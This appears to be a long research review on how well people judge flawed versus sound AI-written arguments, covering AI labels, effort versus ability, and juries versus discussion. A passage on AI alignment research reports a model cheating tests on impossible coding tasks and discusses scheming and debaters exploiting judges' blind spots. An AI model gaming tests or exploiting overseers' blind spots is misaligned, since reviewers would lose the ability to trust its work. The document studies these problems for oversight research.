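| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

People who saw a label saying a comment was written by AI rated fallacious comments about as harshly as people who saw no label, and the small difference could be due to chance. A label saying it was written by a human raised the ratings of fallacious comments by nearly a point and left those of sound comments about the same, so people became much worse at telling the two apart. People who saw the human label were just as confident in their ratings as those who saw the AI label.

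Sound comments got similar ratings under every label, which might explain why Gallegos and colleagues found no effect with messages that had no planted flaws. The human label's effect is surprisingly large for a single sentence and needs replicating. The AI label had little chance to help, because Nahar and colleagues told everyone at the start that the study was about errors in reasoning. People scrolling through a website are probably less alert, so the label might help them more.

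If the result holds, it's a problem for labelling laws. Once most AI text is labelled, readers may assume that a person wrote anything without a label. Wang and colleagues warn that this could make people trust unlabelled false claims. Someone could then help a bad argument succeed by leaving off the label or falsely claiming that a person wrote it.

### Whether readers look harder

A few experiments have measured how much people scrutinize a text, as distinct from how much they trust it, by recording what they did. In one, by Nahar and colleagues, participants who saw either of the two labels that put a human first took about 25 minutes, while the others took about 28.

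Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave readers tokens to use to see the source behind a news article. Readers checked the source of 31% of articles with no label, 42% of those with a one-line AI label and 46% of those with a detailed one. The one-line label didn't reduce trust, so readers can apparently check more without trusting less. But the analysis included only 34 readers, and all of them read the unlabelled articles first. They believed that their tokens were limited, and eight said they had used one because they had reached the last article, so some may have checked fewer unlabelled articles to save tokens for later. In interviews, more readers said they had checked out of interest in the topic than out of distrust.

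Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, measured effort by how much people edited. They paid 297 people with a background in computer science to improve abstracts of research papers, and offered a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Editors who knew that an AI had written the abstract changed 210 characters on average, compared with 245 for those who didn't know. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the label made them work harder. Editors of human abstracts changed 248 characters when they knew who had written them and 310 when they didn't, a statistically significant drop. As in the fallacy experiment, people put in less effort when they thought a human had written the text.

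One result seems to point the other way. In *Human or machine?*, Cao and Zhou (2026) asked 60 translation students to correct two Chinese translations of an English text, one labelled as AI and the other as human, and swapped the labels for half the students. On average, students made 7.48 changes to the translation labelled as AI and 6.35 to the one labelled as human, and they gave the AI-labelled translation a lower score. But the human label may have made them lenient, since there was no unlabelled translation for comparison. The students could also check each sentence against the English original. Someone reading an argument about machine consciousness has no such reference, so suspicion may do little except lower their opinion of the argument.

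Some people miss the label or forget it. Prajod and colleagues excluded six of their 40 participants for missing at least one label, and in *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment with short stories, 14% of readers couldn't recall a label they had been shown just before reading. People who do notice a label may be less interested in learning more. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, people who saw labels on posts with AI-generated images believed the posts less, but were also slightly less likely to say they would look for more information.

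People who see an AI label often think a little less of the text, but they mostly seem to scrutinise it about as much as people who see no label. It may still be worth telling reviewers that an AI wrote an argument, because otherwise some of them will assume that a person did. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of people who saw no label thought a human had written the message. Nobody knows whether a reader's own guess has the same effect as a label. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), readers who mistook AI-generated health conversations for human ones found them no more credible than readers who recognised the AI did.

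## Whether readers lack effort or lack ability

Readers who know that an AI wrote an argument mostly don't read it more closely, and some researchers suspect that closer reading wouldn't help much. A reader can miss a flaw because she didn't look for it, or because she lacks the knowledge or skill to see it even after an hour of looking. Giving readers more time or paying them to find flaws helps only if they weren't already trying.

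### What each view predicts

Suppose a reader accepts 80 of 100 sound arguments and 60 of 100 flawed ones. An experimenter then gives her far more time and a bonus for correct verdicts. This table gives invented examples of what might happen.

| Reader | Sound accepted (of 100) | Flawed accepted (of 100) | d' | Right decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 60 | 0.59 | 120 |
| After, if she had lacked effort | 85 | 40 | 1.29 | 145 |
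| After, if she lacks ability and comes to trust the AI more | 88 | 72 | 0.59 | 116 |
| After, if she lacks ability and comes to trust it less | 68 | 45 | 0.59 | 123 |

An extra hour should raise a reader's d', which measures how well she tells flawed arguments from sound ones, if she had been skimming. If she can't see the flaws, the hour may change how confident she is or how readily she accepts arguments, but her d' should stay the same.

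Lack of ability can also look like laziness, since someone who expects to learn nothing from checking won't bother. Experimenters therefore need to record how hard people tried as well as how well they did. The students in Nairobi who could earn more than a month's income worked longer on every puzzle but improved clearly only on the bat-and-ball ones. Lack of effort seems to have held them back on those puzzles, and lack of ability on the rest.

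### Sixteen hours of research

Recchia and colleagues gave readers of AI answers much more time than most experimenters do. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, an OpenAI model now far behind the best, and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots, and revised their estimate again. Participants knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

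Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up when checking its answer. For one Lojban question, the two translations differed by a single word, and the list suggested finding the exact meaning of each.

After roughly 16 hours of research each, people with the list got 73% of the questions right and people without it got 74%. Somebody who accepted all of GPT-4's answers without reading them would have scored 75%.

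Participants could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. Those without the list raised the odds they gave GPT-4's answer by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong. If anything, the list made people worse at this, since those who had it moved just as far towards wrong answers but less far towards right ones.

As participants did their research, they grew more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. When they found no evidence against an answer, many participants took this as a sign that the AI was right. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

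That reasoning isn't necessarily biased, though. Suppose a reader knows that the AI is right 75% of the time, and that her research exposes only 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing wrong, she should now think the answer is 81% likely to be right. Even an unbiased reader with weak research skills would therefore become more confident in most of the wrong answers. The rise in confidence could come from bias, lack of skill, or both, and the experiment can't separate them.

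The researchers also changed the pay partway through, so the study is a rough test of effort. All participants earned $17.50 per question. The last 39 could earn another $15 for nearly every question they got right, and the researchers told them they could spend longer than 20 minutes, though few did. People without the list scored 74% with or without the bonus, while people with the list scored 72% without it and 75% with it. People still became more confident in wrong answers during the research. The researchers didn't assign the bonus at random and changed some instructions at the same time, but the results don't suggest that the freelancers had been putting in less effort than they could.

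Ten other people searched the web without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied widely. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Chance alone would give scores on 48 questions a standard deviation of about six percentage points. The standard deviation was 12 points for these ten people and only four to six for those who saw GPT-4's answers. The group of ten was small and the researchers recruited it separately, but people seem to have differed a good deal in how well they could research these questions. Reading the AI's answer first seems to have pulled both strong and weak researchers towards the AI's own score.

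### Good scores without judging any argument

In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues reanalysed, people with a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and people working alone. They could have done so without judging any argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55%, while the chatbot scores 70%. If she answers when she knows and copies the chatbot when she doesn't, she will score about 82%. This strategy gives her no advantage over the chatbot if the chatbot already knows everything she knows.

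The transcripts partly fit this explanation. On the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. People probably also sent more messages about harder questions, so the conversations may not have caused the mistakes. On questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. Copying the chatbot when in doubt can't explain the improvement there, so some of those people may have been judging what it told them.

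Recchia and colleagues then ran a smaller experiment with 192 people, who each questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems in law, medicine or Lojban. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who questioned it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time.

In 72 cases, participants reached the right answer to a question the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. In 20 of these, the model gave the participant the right answer. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, combined what they learned by questioning it in different ways, or did both. This takes some skill, but it depends on the AI contradicting itself, and people would have little to catch if the AI stuck consistently to a mistaken view.

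### Richer advice and the same judgement

If readers lack ability, it might help to show them more of the AI's reasoning. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this on 240 people who had bought or looked at used cars. Each person saw 16 real advertisements, with photographs and technical details, and judged whether the price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each car and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only that verdict. Others also saw an explanation, the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the technical details, or both.

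| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d' | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 0.24 | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 0.33 | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 65% | 0.38 | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose with each addition, but people with the fullest advice followed more of the wrong verdicts as well as more of the right ones. The groups' d' values, which measure how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones and were calculated from the published rates, differ by no more than chance could easily produce. The additions made people more willing to follow the AI (a criterion shift), which raised accuracy only because the AI was usually right. People who followed every verdict would have scored 75%, better than any of the four groups.

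Much of the change came from cars on which the two separate verdicts agreed. The researchers had chosen the advertisements so that the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed than when they conflicted. Yet people caught only 25% of the AI's mistakes on those cars when they could see the agreement, compared with 37.5% when they couldn't. Both verdicts came from the same model, so the second added less than it seemed to. Seeing the verdicts conflict didn't change what people did.

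Mishra and colleagues suggest that the additions described how the AI reached its view but gave people nothing new about the car. A long AI-written argument may have the same effect on a reader who can't check its premises.

### Explanations that don't support their conclusion

Readers can sometimes see from the text alone that a conclusion doesn't follow, but they usually need outside knowledge to see that a premise is false. An experiment with news headlines suggests that this difference matters. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and people could change their rating. About half of them also read GPT-3's explanation of the label. GPT-3 is much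 older and weaker than today's models.

Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Some of the deceptive explanations were logically valid, so they would have proved the label right if true. Others only seemed to support it. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid. Danry and colleagues suggest that some readers noticed that these explanations didn't support the label, and they recommend teaching people logic.

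The evidence for this is thin. Readers who spotted a flawed argument against a true headline should have believed the headline more. The estimate for true headlines was −0.31, which appears to mean that readers believed them less, though it wasn't statistically significant. Invalid explanations may have made people doubt any headline they accompanied.

More reflective people weren't significantly better at resisting wrong labels either, with or without an explanation. But the study measured reflection only crudely, with three puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, and this part of the analysis was exploratory. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation for it. These results would be odd if readers were failing because they lacked reflection or knowledge, though people's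 ratings of their own knowledge are a poor guide to what they know.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to find than human ones

Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as AI agents take over more of the research on AI alignment. They worry most about safety assessments, which estimate how likely the next AI system is to be scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They base this on several arguments, not on experimental findings.

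Training on human approval is the reason with the most evidence. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 80, and training removes 75 of those 80. Reviewers will miss 20 of the 25 mistakes left. Any remaining mistake is now four times as likely to escape notice, as Bowkis and colleagues say, but reviewers miss the same number as before. Reviewers are worse off only if training also teaches the model new mistakes that look convincing, or if finding so few mistakes makes them careless.

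*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) shows that wording can make a flaw harder to spot. People identified fallacies about 14.5% less well, in relative terms, after AI models reworded the arguments to make them more emotional. The share of arguments in which they saw any fallacy fell from about 91% to 86%. The effect is modest, and it came from instructing models to reword arguments, not from training them on approval. Readers found the reworded arguments hardly any more convincing than the originals.

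AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers used to human mistakes might not look for this. But strange mistakes can also be easier to notice than familiar ones, and anyone who reads the file name would catch this one. We don't yet know how much harder the strangeness makes mistakes to find.

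Some arguments may rest on concepts that people don't have. In these cases the problem is almost by definition a lack of ability, since no amount of time or money will let a reader check a step she can't understand. She can reject all such arguments, but then she also rejects the sound ones.

Mistakes in AI research may also be more closely linked, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new system is safe. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,024. If all ten depend on one doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper. A reviewer could read every paper carefully, find no mistakes, and still end up badly overconfident. Human research has the same weakness, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse when one model does most of the work. They add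 that the volume of AI research will push reviewers to hurry, which is a problem of effort rather than ability.

Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current mistakes are fairly easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Reviewers can find that kind of cheating by reading the code, but a conceptual argument has no code to read. Bowkis and colleagues propose a direct test of their claim, in which one team has an AI hide mistakes in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

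### Lay readers, weak guidance and two-way questions

Recchia and colleagues think their results provide little evidence about methods better than the ones they tried. Their guidance was weak. Experts who reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A model that misunderstands a question is unlikely to give good advice on checking its answer. Similarly, in the experiments with AI judges, a critic helped only when it was clearly better than the judge. Recchia and colleagues' study was also designed to detect an improvement of about four questions out of 48, so it could have missed a smaller one.

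Another objection is that the participants were lay people. Experts don't automatically use AI advice better, though surgeons would surely have done better on the surgery questions and a developer would want experts to judge its research. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people whether examples of praise for a student were effective. Both groups had advice from GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time.

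| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d' | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 82% | 70% | 0.40 | 71.6% |
| Lay people | 89% | 80% | 0.41 | 75.5% |

These figures are averages over the four ways of presenting the advice. The tutors caught more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice. Their d' was almost the same as that of the lay people, so they were more sceptical but hardly differed in their ability to tell good advice from bad. Without any AI, the tutors did no better than the lay people, at 69.6% against 71.4%, so their training apparently gave them no advantage on this task. The study shows that professional status isn't enough, but it doesn't show how people with greater ability would do. In the car experiment, participants who knew more about cars rejected more of the AI's wrong verdicts.

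Questions with two possible answers also limit what these experiments can show. A participant who doubts GPT-4's reasoning on a surgery question still has to choose one of two answers, and the AI's is usually more likely to be correct. She could find a serious flaw in the explanation and rightly keep the AI's answer anyway, and her score wouldn't show that she had found the flaw. Someone judging an argument about machine consciousness could, for example, accept the conclusion while rejecting the argument, or report which step fails.

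### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

To separate effort from ability directly, researchers would have to give people a mix of sound and flawed AI-written arguments, vary their time, pay or chance to discuss, and measure how well they tell the two kinds apart (d'). No published experiment seems to have done this. The Czech experiments on moral arguments varied time, but they used only one strong and one weak argument for the same conclusion, and they asked people about the conclusion rather than the arguments. Nahar and colleagues used both sound and fallacious comments but varied only the label.

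*Who Thinks First?* (2026) has the most suitable materials for this question. Participants wrote about the four-day working week using summaries of four sources, two for it and two against. They then judged eight AI-written passages of about 150 words each, without AI help but with the sources in front of them. Four passages were sound, and the other four either misreported the evidence or drew conclusions it didn't support. The researchers had checked these flaws by hand. They recorded how often people were right and how long they took, but they don't appear to have varied the time, the pay or the chance to discuss.

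The missing experiment could use the same passages. People can catch misreported evidence by comparing a passage with its source. This mostly takes patience, so a bonus should help if readers lack effort. Spotting a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence takes more judgement, and a bonus might help much less with that. Measuring d' reliably would take far more than eight passages per reader, or a great many readers.

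## Whether judges should talk or vote separately

If one judge misses a flaw, another may see it. Judges can discuss the argument, so that whoever has the best reason explains it to the rest, or vote separately, so that mistakes people make for different reasons cancel out. Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, describe this choice as a trade-off, because people who talk may reason better but their opinions are no longer independent.

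Suppose five people read a flawed argument, and each has a 20% chance of spotting the flaw. If they vote separately, a majority spots it only 6% of the time. If they talk, and anyone who sees the flaw can always convince the others (truth wins), the group catches it 67% of the time. But suppose each reader also has a 10% chance of thinking up a bad objection to a sound argument. If bad objections are just as convincing as good ones, the group that talks will reject 41% of sound arguments, while the group that votes will reject fewer than 1%. So talking works when people can tell good objections from bad ones, and voting separately works when most readers are right on their own.

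### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet worked out the case for voting in 1785. Suppose three people vote on whether an argument is sound, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Larger juries are right more often, and a large enough one is almost certainly right. If each voter is usually wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

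| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 71.0% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 29.0% | 2% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes results of this kind as the technical core of arguments that democracies tend to make good decisions. For somebody judging AI arguments the second row matters as much as the first, because readers can be right more than half the time overall and still miss most of the flawed arguments. Take readers who each accept 80 of 100 sound arguments and 60 of 100 flawed ones. They are right 60% of the time, but only 40% of the time when the argument is flawed. Here is what happens if seven of them vote independently:

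| Decision rule | Sound accepted (of 100) | Flawed accepted (of 100) | d' | Right decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 80 | 60 | 0.59 | 120 |
| Accept if at least 4 of 7 accept | 97 | 71 | 1.28 | 126 |
| Accept if at least 5 of 7 accept | 85 | 42 | 1.25 | 143 |

Taking seven votes instead of one doubles d', which measures how well the panel tells sound arguments from flawed ones. But a simple majority loses most of this gain because it accepts more flawed arguments than a single reader would. Requiring five of the seven votes to accept an argument fixes this. However, choosing the right threshold requires knowing how often readers fall for flawed arguments. The surprisingly popular rule is meant to estimate this kind of information from readers' predictions of the vote.

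### When mistakes go together

The theorem also requires voters to make mistakes independently, which people who have read the same text rarely do. Suppose that half of the time all three voters copy one shared verdict, perhaps because they all find the same sentence persuasive, and otherwise judge independently. Each is still right 60% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls from 64.8% to 62.4%. Even a million voters would be right only 80% of the time, because in half of all cases they would share a single verdict.

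Statisticians express the loss as a number of effective votes. If k judges' mistakes have an average correlation of φ with each other, their votes are worth roughly

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent ones. With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine votes. With a correlation of 0.39, they are worth 2.2.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine AI models from seven companies or model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. This is a small version of judging an argument. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had been just as accurate but had made independent mistakes, their majority would have been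 right about 94% of the time.

The models were also wrong on 9.1% of the 319 pairs where they all agreed, whereas independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Using models from different companies barely helped, because their mistakes were nearly as alike as those of models from the same company. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their mistakes slightly more alike. The human annotators did better, and ten of them were worth between four and six independent votes on the three sets of sentences Kohli used. That comparison is rough, because the same annotators' majority defined the right answer.

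*SLMJury* (2026) reports much the same for AI models that marked answers right or wrong. The best jury of three scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. When judges debated each other, the jury never scored higher than its strongest member.

### People who had just read an AI debate

The most relevant evidence comes from Carro and colleagues, who compared discussion with separate voting among people judging AI arguments. Their five experiments involved 507 people and ten scientific or technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an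 existing market, or paid for exploratory research and gave up. The researchers took the true statements from reliable sources but didn't have experts check them.

Participants first said which of two general claims they believed, for instance that humans had or had never built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half started out wrong, which let them see whether a debate corrected mistaken people or misled those who were already right. Participants then chose between two specific statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. In one experiment, 127 of them then joined chat rooms in groups of two to four, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. They talked for three to ten minutes and chose a third time.

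| | Before the debate | After the debate | After talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who went on to talk | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote of three, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Discussion had almost no effect on accuracy. Six people corrected a wrong answer, and seven gave up a right one. But average confidence rose from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale. In these experiments, consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate, and their confidence rose even more.

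The voting figures look much better, but nobody actually voted. The researchers took 216 people from three of the experiments, sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted their answers as votes. That's a reasonable way to study voting, since real voters wouldn't have influenced each other either. However, the voting rows give the accuracy of group verdicts, while the talking row gives the accuracy of individuals, and the researchers don't report what the chat groups would have decided by majority.

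Most of the rise from 43.1% to 62.5% also comes from the debate, not the vote. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. A majority vote of three independent people with that accuracy should be right about 63% of the time, almost exactly what the groups scored, so voting added perhaps four percentage points. Before the debate, when individuals were right slightly less than half the time, the majority vote did worse than they did.

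Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer for two more of the 72 groups, which could easily be luck. It may still help, because confident people were right more often. Among people who had read a debate but not yet talked, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. Confidence is presumably a worse guide after a conversation that raises everyone's confidence without making them more accurate, so a panel that wants to use it should record it before people talk.

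Voting was least useful when most members of a group had started with the wrong general belief about the topic, which is when a panel would need it most. After the debate, the majority in these groups was right 42% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, compared with 83% in groups where most had started with the right belief. None of these subgroup figures is statistically firm.

Carro and colleagues also ran juries of AI models, which were told to start with right or wrong beliefs. Three copies of one model that had to reach a consensus did worse after deliberating, falling from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. This looks like conformity, with judges responding to the disagreement itself rather than to the others' reasons. Juries of seven different models, without a consensus requirement, improved from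 58% to 64%, while juries of seven identical models got slightly worse. The mixed juries had also been given different personalities, so the researchers can't tell whether the variety of models or of personalities helped.

### Talk helps when most people are wrong

In the Carro experiment, talking neither helped nor hurt on average, but an average can hide a pattern like the one Burdea and Woon found. They had 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh judge, in groups of five, whether statements were true. Half the statements concerned facts, mostly about politics, such as whether the national debt more than doubled under Ronald Reagan. The other half were claims by politicians that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Each member earned a dollar if the majority vote was right. Only some groups could chat before voting, for up to three minutes.

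The researchers then sorted the statements by the share of students who had leaned toward the correct answer before any voting or discussion. They called a statement easy if that share was above 60% and hard if it was below 40%.

| Statements | Individual votes, no talk | Group decisions, no talk | Individual votes after talk | Group decisions after talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
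| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |
| All | 52% | 53% | 60% | 60% |

When group members voted without talking, the results matched Condorcet's theorem almost exactly. The theorem predicts that a majority of five independent voters will be right 92% of the time if each voter is right 77% of the time, and the groups matched that figure. If each voter is right only 33% of the time, it predicts that the majority will be right about 20% of the time, and the groups were right 22% of the time.

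Discussion made individual votes more accurate at every level of difficulty, but it made group decisions on easy statements less accurate. After talking, members mostly voted the same way, so a group of five was about as accurate as one of its members, as the nearly identical last two columns show. On easy statements, groups therefore lost the benefit of combining five separate votes. On hard statements, voting alike helped, because separate votes would have been mostly wrong, and discussion had also made individual votes a little more accurate. According to the chat transcripts, students shared related facts, raised doubts and reasoned together, especially about the harder statements.

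A flawed AI argument does little damage if most readers reject it on sight. The dangerous ones resemble the hard statements. A flawed argument that fools two readers in three will nearly always get past a vote, and discussion gives a panel a better chance of catching it. But discussion also makes the panel less reliable on arguments that most readers judge correctly, including sound ones. Nobody has tested this with arguments. The students judged short factual claims, which the researchers classified as easy or hard after collecting the data, although the result held up under other classifications.

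### Social media posts and lies about holidays

When people start out mostly right, voting should work at least as well as discussion. Researchers at Stanford tested this with social media posts about health, science and civics, half of them true. They had 40 groups of three students discuss each post and agree on a verdict, while 124 students worked alone. The groups were right 80% of the time and the individuals 76%. Groups caught 89.5% of the false posts and individuals 82.1%, while both did about equally well on the true ones. So the groups were better at telling true posts from false ones, rather than just more suspicious.

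The researchers then combined the verdicts of random trios of students who had worked alone. Majority votes of these trios were right 84% of the time. They did at least as well as the groups that talked, though not significantly better. Requiring the trios to be unanimous cut accuracy to 46%.

Lie detection is closer to judging an argument because people have little to go on except how convincing the text seems. In *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues gave 250 people 16 written accounts of holidays, half of them invented. Most participants judged each story, then read the verdicts and reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 earlier participants and could change their minds, with no live discussion. Their d', a measure of how well they told true stories from invented ones, rose only slightly, and a comparison group that read a short summary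 of the story instead did not do significantly worse (p = 0.051).

Reading 13 opinions helped no more than reading one. About 70% of the verdicts people saw were right. If the wrong verdicts had been independent, the majority of 13 would have been right about 94% of the time, but participants were right about two-thirds of the time. Either the mistakes were far from independent or people gave more weight to their own hunch than to the count, and probably both. This suggests that a panel should count the votes itself, since readers who see them seem to make little use of them.

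Earlier research on live groups is mixed. Hamlin and colleagues describe experiments by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley in which groups that talked were consistently better than individuals at spotting lies, though not at recognising truths. Two other teams found no advantage for pairs or small groups.

### Many small conversations

A panel can mix the two methods by splitting into small groups that talk separately and then combining the groups' answers. This keeps some independence while letting people exchange reasons.

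Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tried this on 5,180 people at a live event. A researcher asked the audience for numerical estimates, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to write down each one. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Afterwards, people gave their own estimates again.

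Averaging the answers of four groups, 20 people in all, gave an error 49% smaller than averaging the first estimates of 1,400 individuals. A second experiment, with 100 people in a laboratory, produced the same advantage. People who answered a question twice without discussing it hardly improved, so the gain came from the discussion. The group answers were also more accurate than those from any of seven mechanical rules for combining the members' first estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. Laboratory participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

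The benefit depended on having several groups. One group's answer was no better than the average of five independent people's answers, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. Conversation made opinions more alike within each group but less alike between groups, so the groups made large but different mistakes, which averaging removed. Taking one revised opinion from each of several groups reduced the error by 26% compared with taking the same number of opinions from fewer groups.

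It's unclear how far this carries over to arguments. When groups estimate a number, one can guess too high and another too low, so their average can land near the truth. Verdicts on an argument can't be averaged this way. Still, a rough calculation from Burdea and Woon's figures suggests that the design could help. Suppose 25 people judge each statement, either by voting separately or by talking in five groups of five and then taking a majority vote of the groups' decisions. Suppose also that the groups' mistakes are independent.

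| Statements | 25 separate votes | Five groups talk, then the groups vote |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | over 99% | 96% |
| Hard | 4% | 39% |

The small groups are only slightly less accurate on the easy statements and much more accurate on the hard ones. Even so, a single group is right about the hard statements only 44% of the time, and pooling the groups' answers lowers that slightly. Splitting people into groups gives a reliable answer only if discussion raises the typical group's accuracy above 50%.

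### Juries for AI debates

In AI debate, debaters can exploit a judge's consistent mistakes, and asking the same judge again doesn't remove them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats these mistakes as a separate problem from random ones. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) proposes debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate, as a partial remedy.

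An invented example shows why this might work. Suppose every judge has one blind spot, where a dishonest debater can always fool them, and is otherwise right 80% of the time. A debater who knows a single judge's blind spot wins every time. If three jurors have different blind spots and the debater can exploit only one at a time, the majority is right only when the other two jurors both are, which happens 64% of the time. With seven such jurors, the majority is right 90% of the time. But if all seven share one blind spot, the debater wins every time.

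Voudouris accepts this limit and adds that voting can amplify a bias that jurors share. If a rhetorical trick makes each juror wrong in 60% of debates, a single juror is right in 40% of them, but a majority vote of seven jurors is right in only 29%.

People do seem to share some of these biases. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues with AI debates about detective stories, 121 of 196 judges (62%) sided with the debater who was exploiting a bias. If jurors like these voted independently in groups of seven, the majority would side with that debater about 74% of the time. Only 13 judges mentioned a bias when explaining their verdict, and they were swayed as often as everyone else, so warning jurors that debaters may manipulate them might not do much. Of the eight who judged by looking for inconsistencies in a debater's story, only two sided with the debater exploiting the bias. Eight people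 is too few to settle anything, but the result fits with the idea that jurors resist a trick when they have something specific to check.

Choosing a varied jury is hard. Experts in a field have read the same books, and people from one profession or country share assumptions they don't notice. Recruiting jurors from different disciplines might make their mistakes less alike, but for an argument about a topic such as whether an AI system could be conscious, it would also bring in people who don't understand the question and are right less often.

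### When to talk and when to vote

Discussion works better than separate votes when a reader who finds the flaw can show it to the others, as when an argument misquotes a source, contradicts itself or draws a conclusion that its premises don't support. One good reader can then correct the whole panel. Discussion is also probably better when the argument is likely to fool most people who read it alone, because a vote then makes things worse. But discussion needs members who disagree at the start.

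Separate votes work better than discussion when most readers would get the answer right by themselves and don't tend to make the same mistakes, as with the social media posts. They are also safer when an objection is hard to prove or refute, because a confident speaker with a bad objection can persuade the whole group in a discussion but casts only one vote when judges vote separately.

A panel judging an argument on an open question usually won't know which case it is in, because nobody can check whether its past verdicts were right. It can at least preserve information if members record a verdict and a confidence rating before anyone speaks, talk in separate small groups, then vote again in private. If members moved towards the initial majority view between the two votes, they may just have conformed. If they moved towards a view that only one or two had held, conformity to the majority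 can't explain the shift, and a good reason or a very persuasive colleague is more likely.

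## Groups in which some of the members are AIs

The arguments for discussion and for voting both assume that a panel's members are separate people, which may not be true when some members are AI systems. An AI member can defend whatever it accepts and answer every objection without tiring, so a person who has noticed a flaw may give up first. Anyone can also run one model several times, and the copies then look like several members who agree independently.

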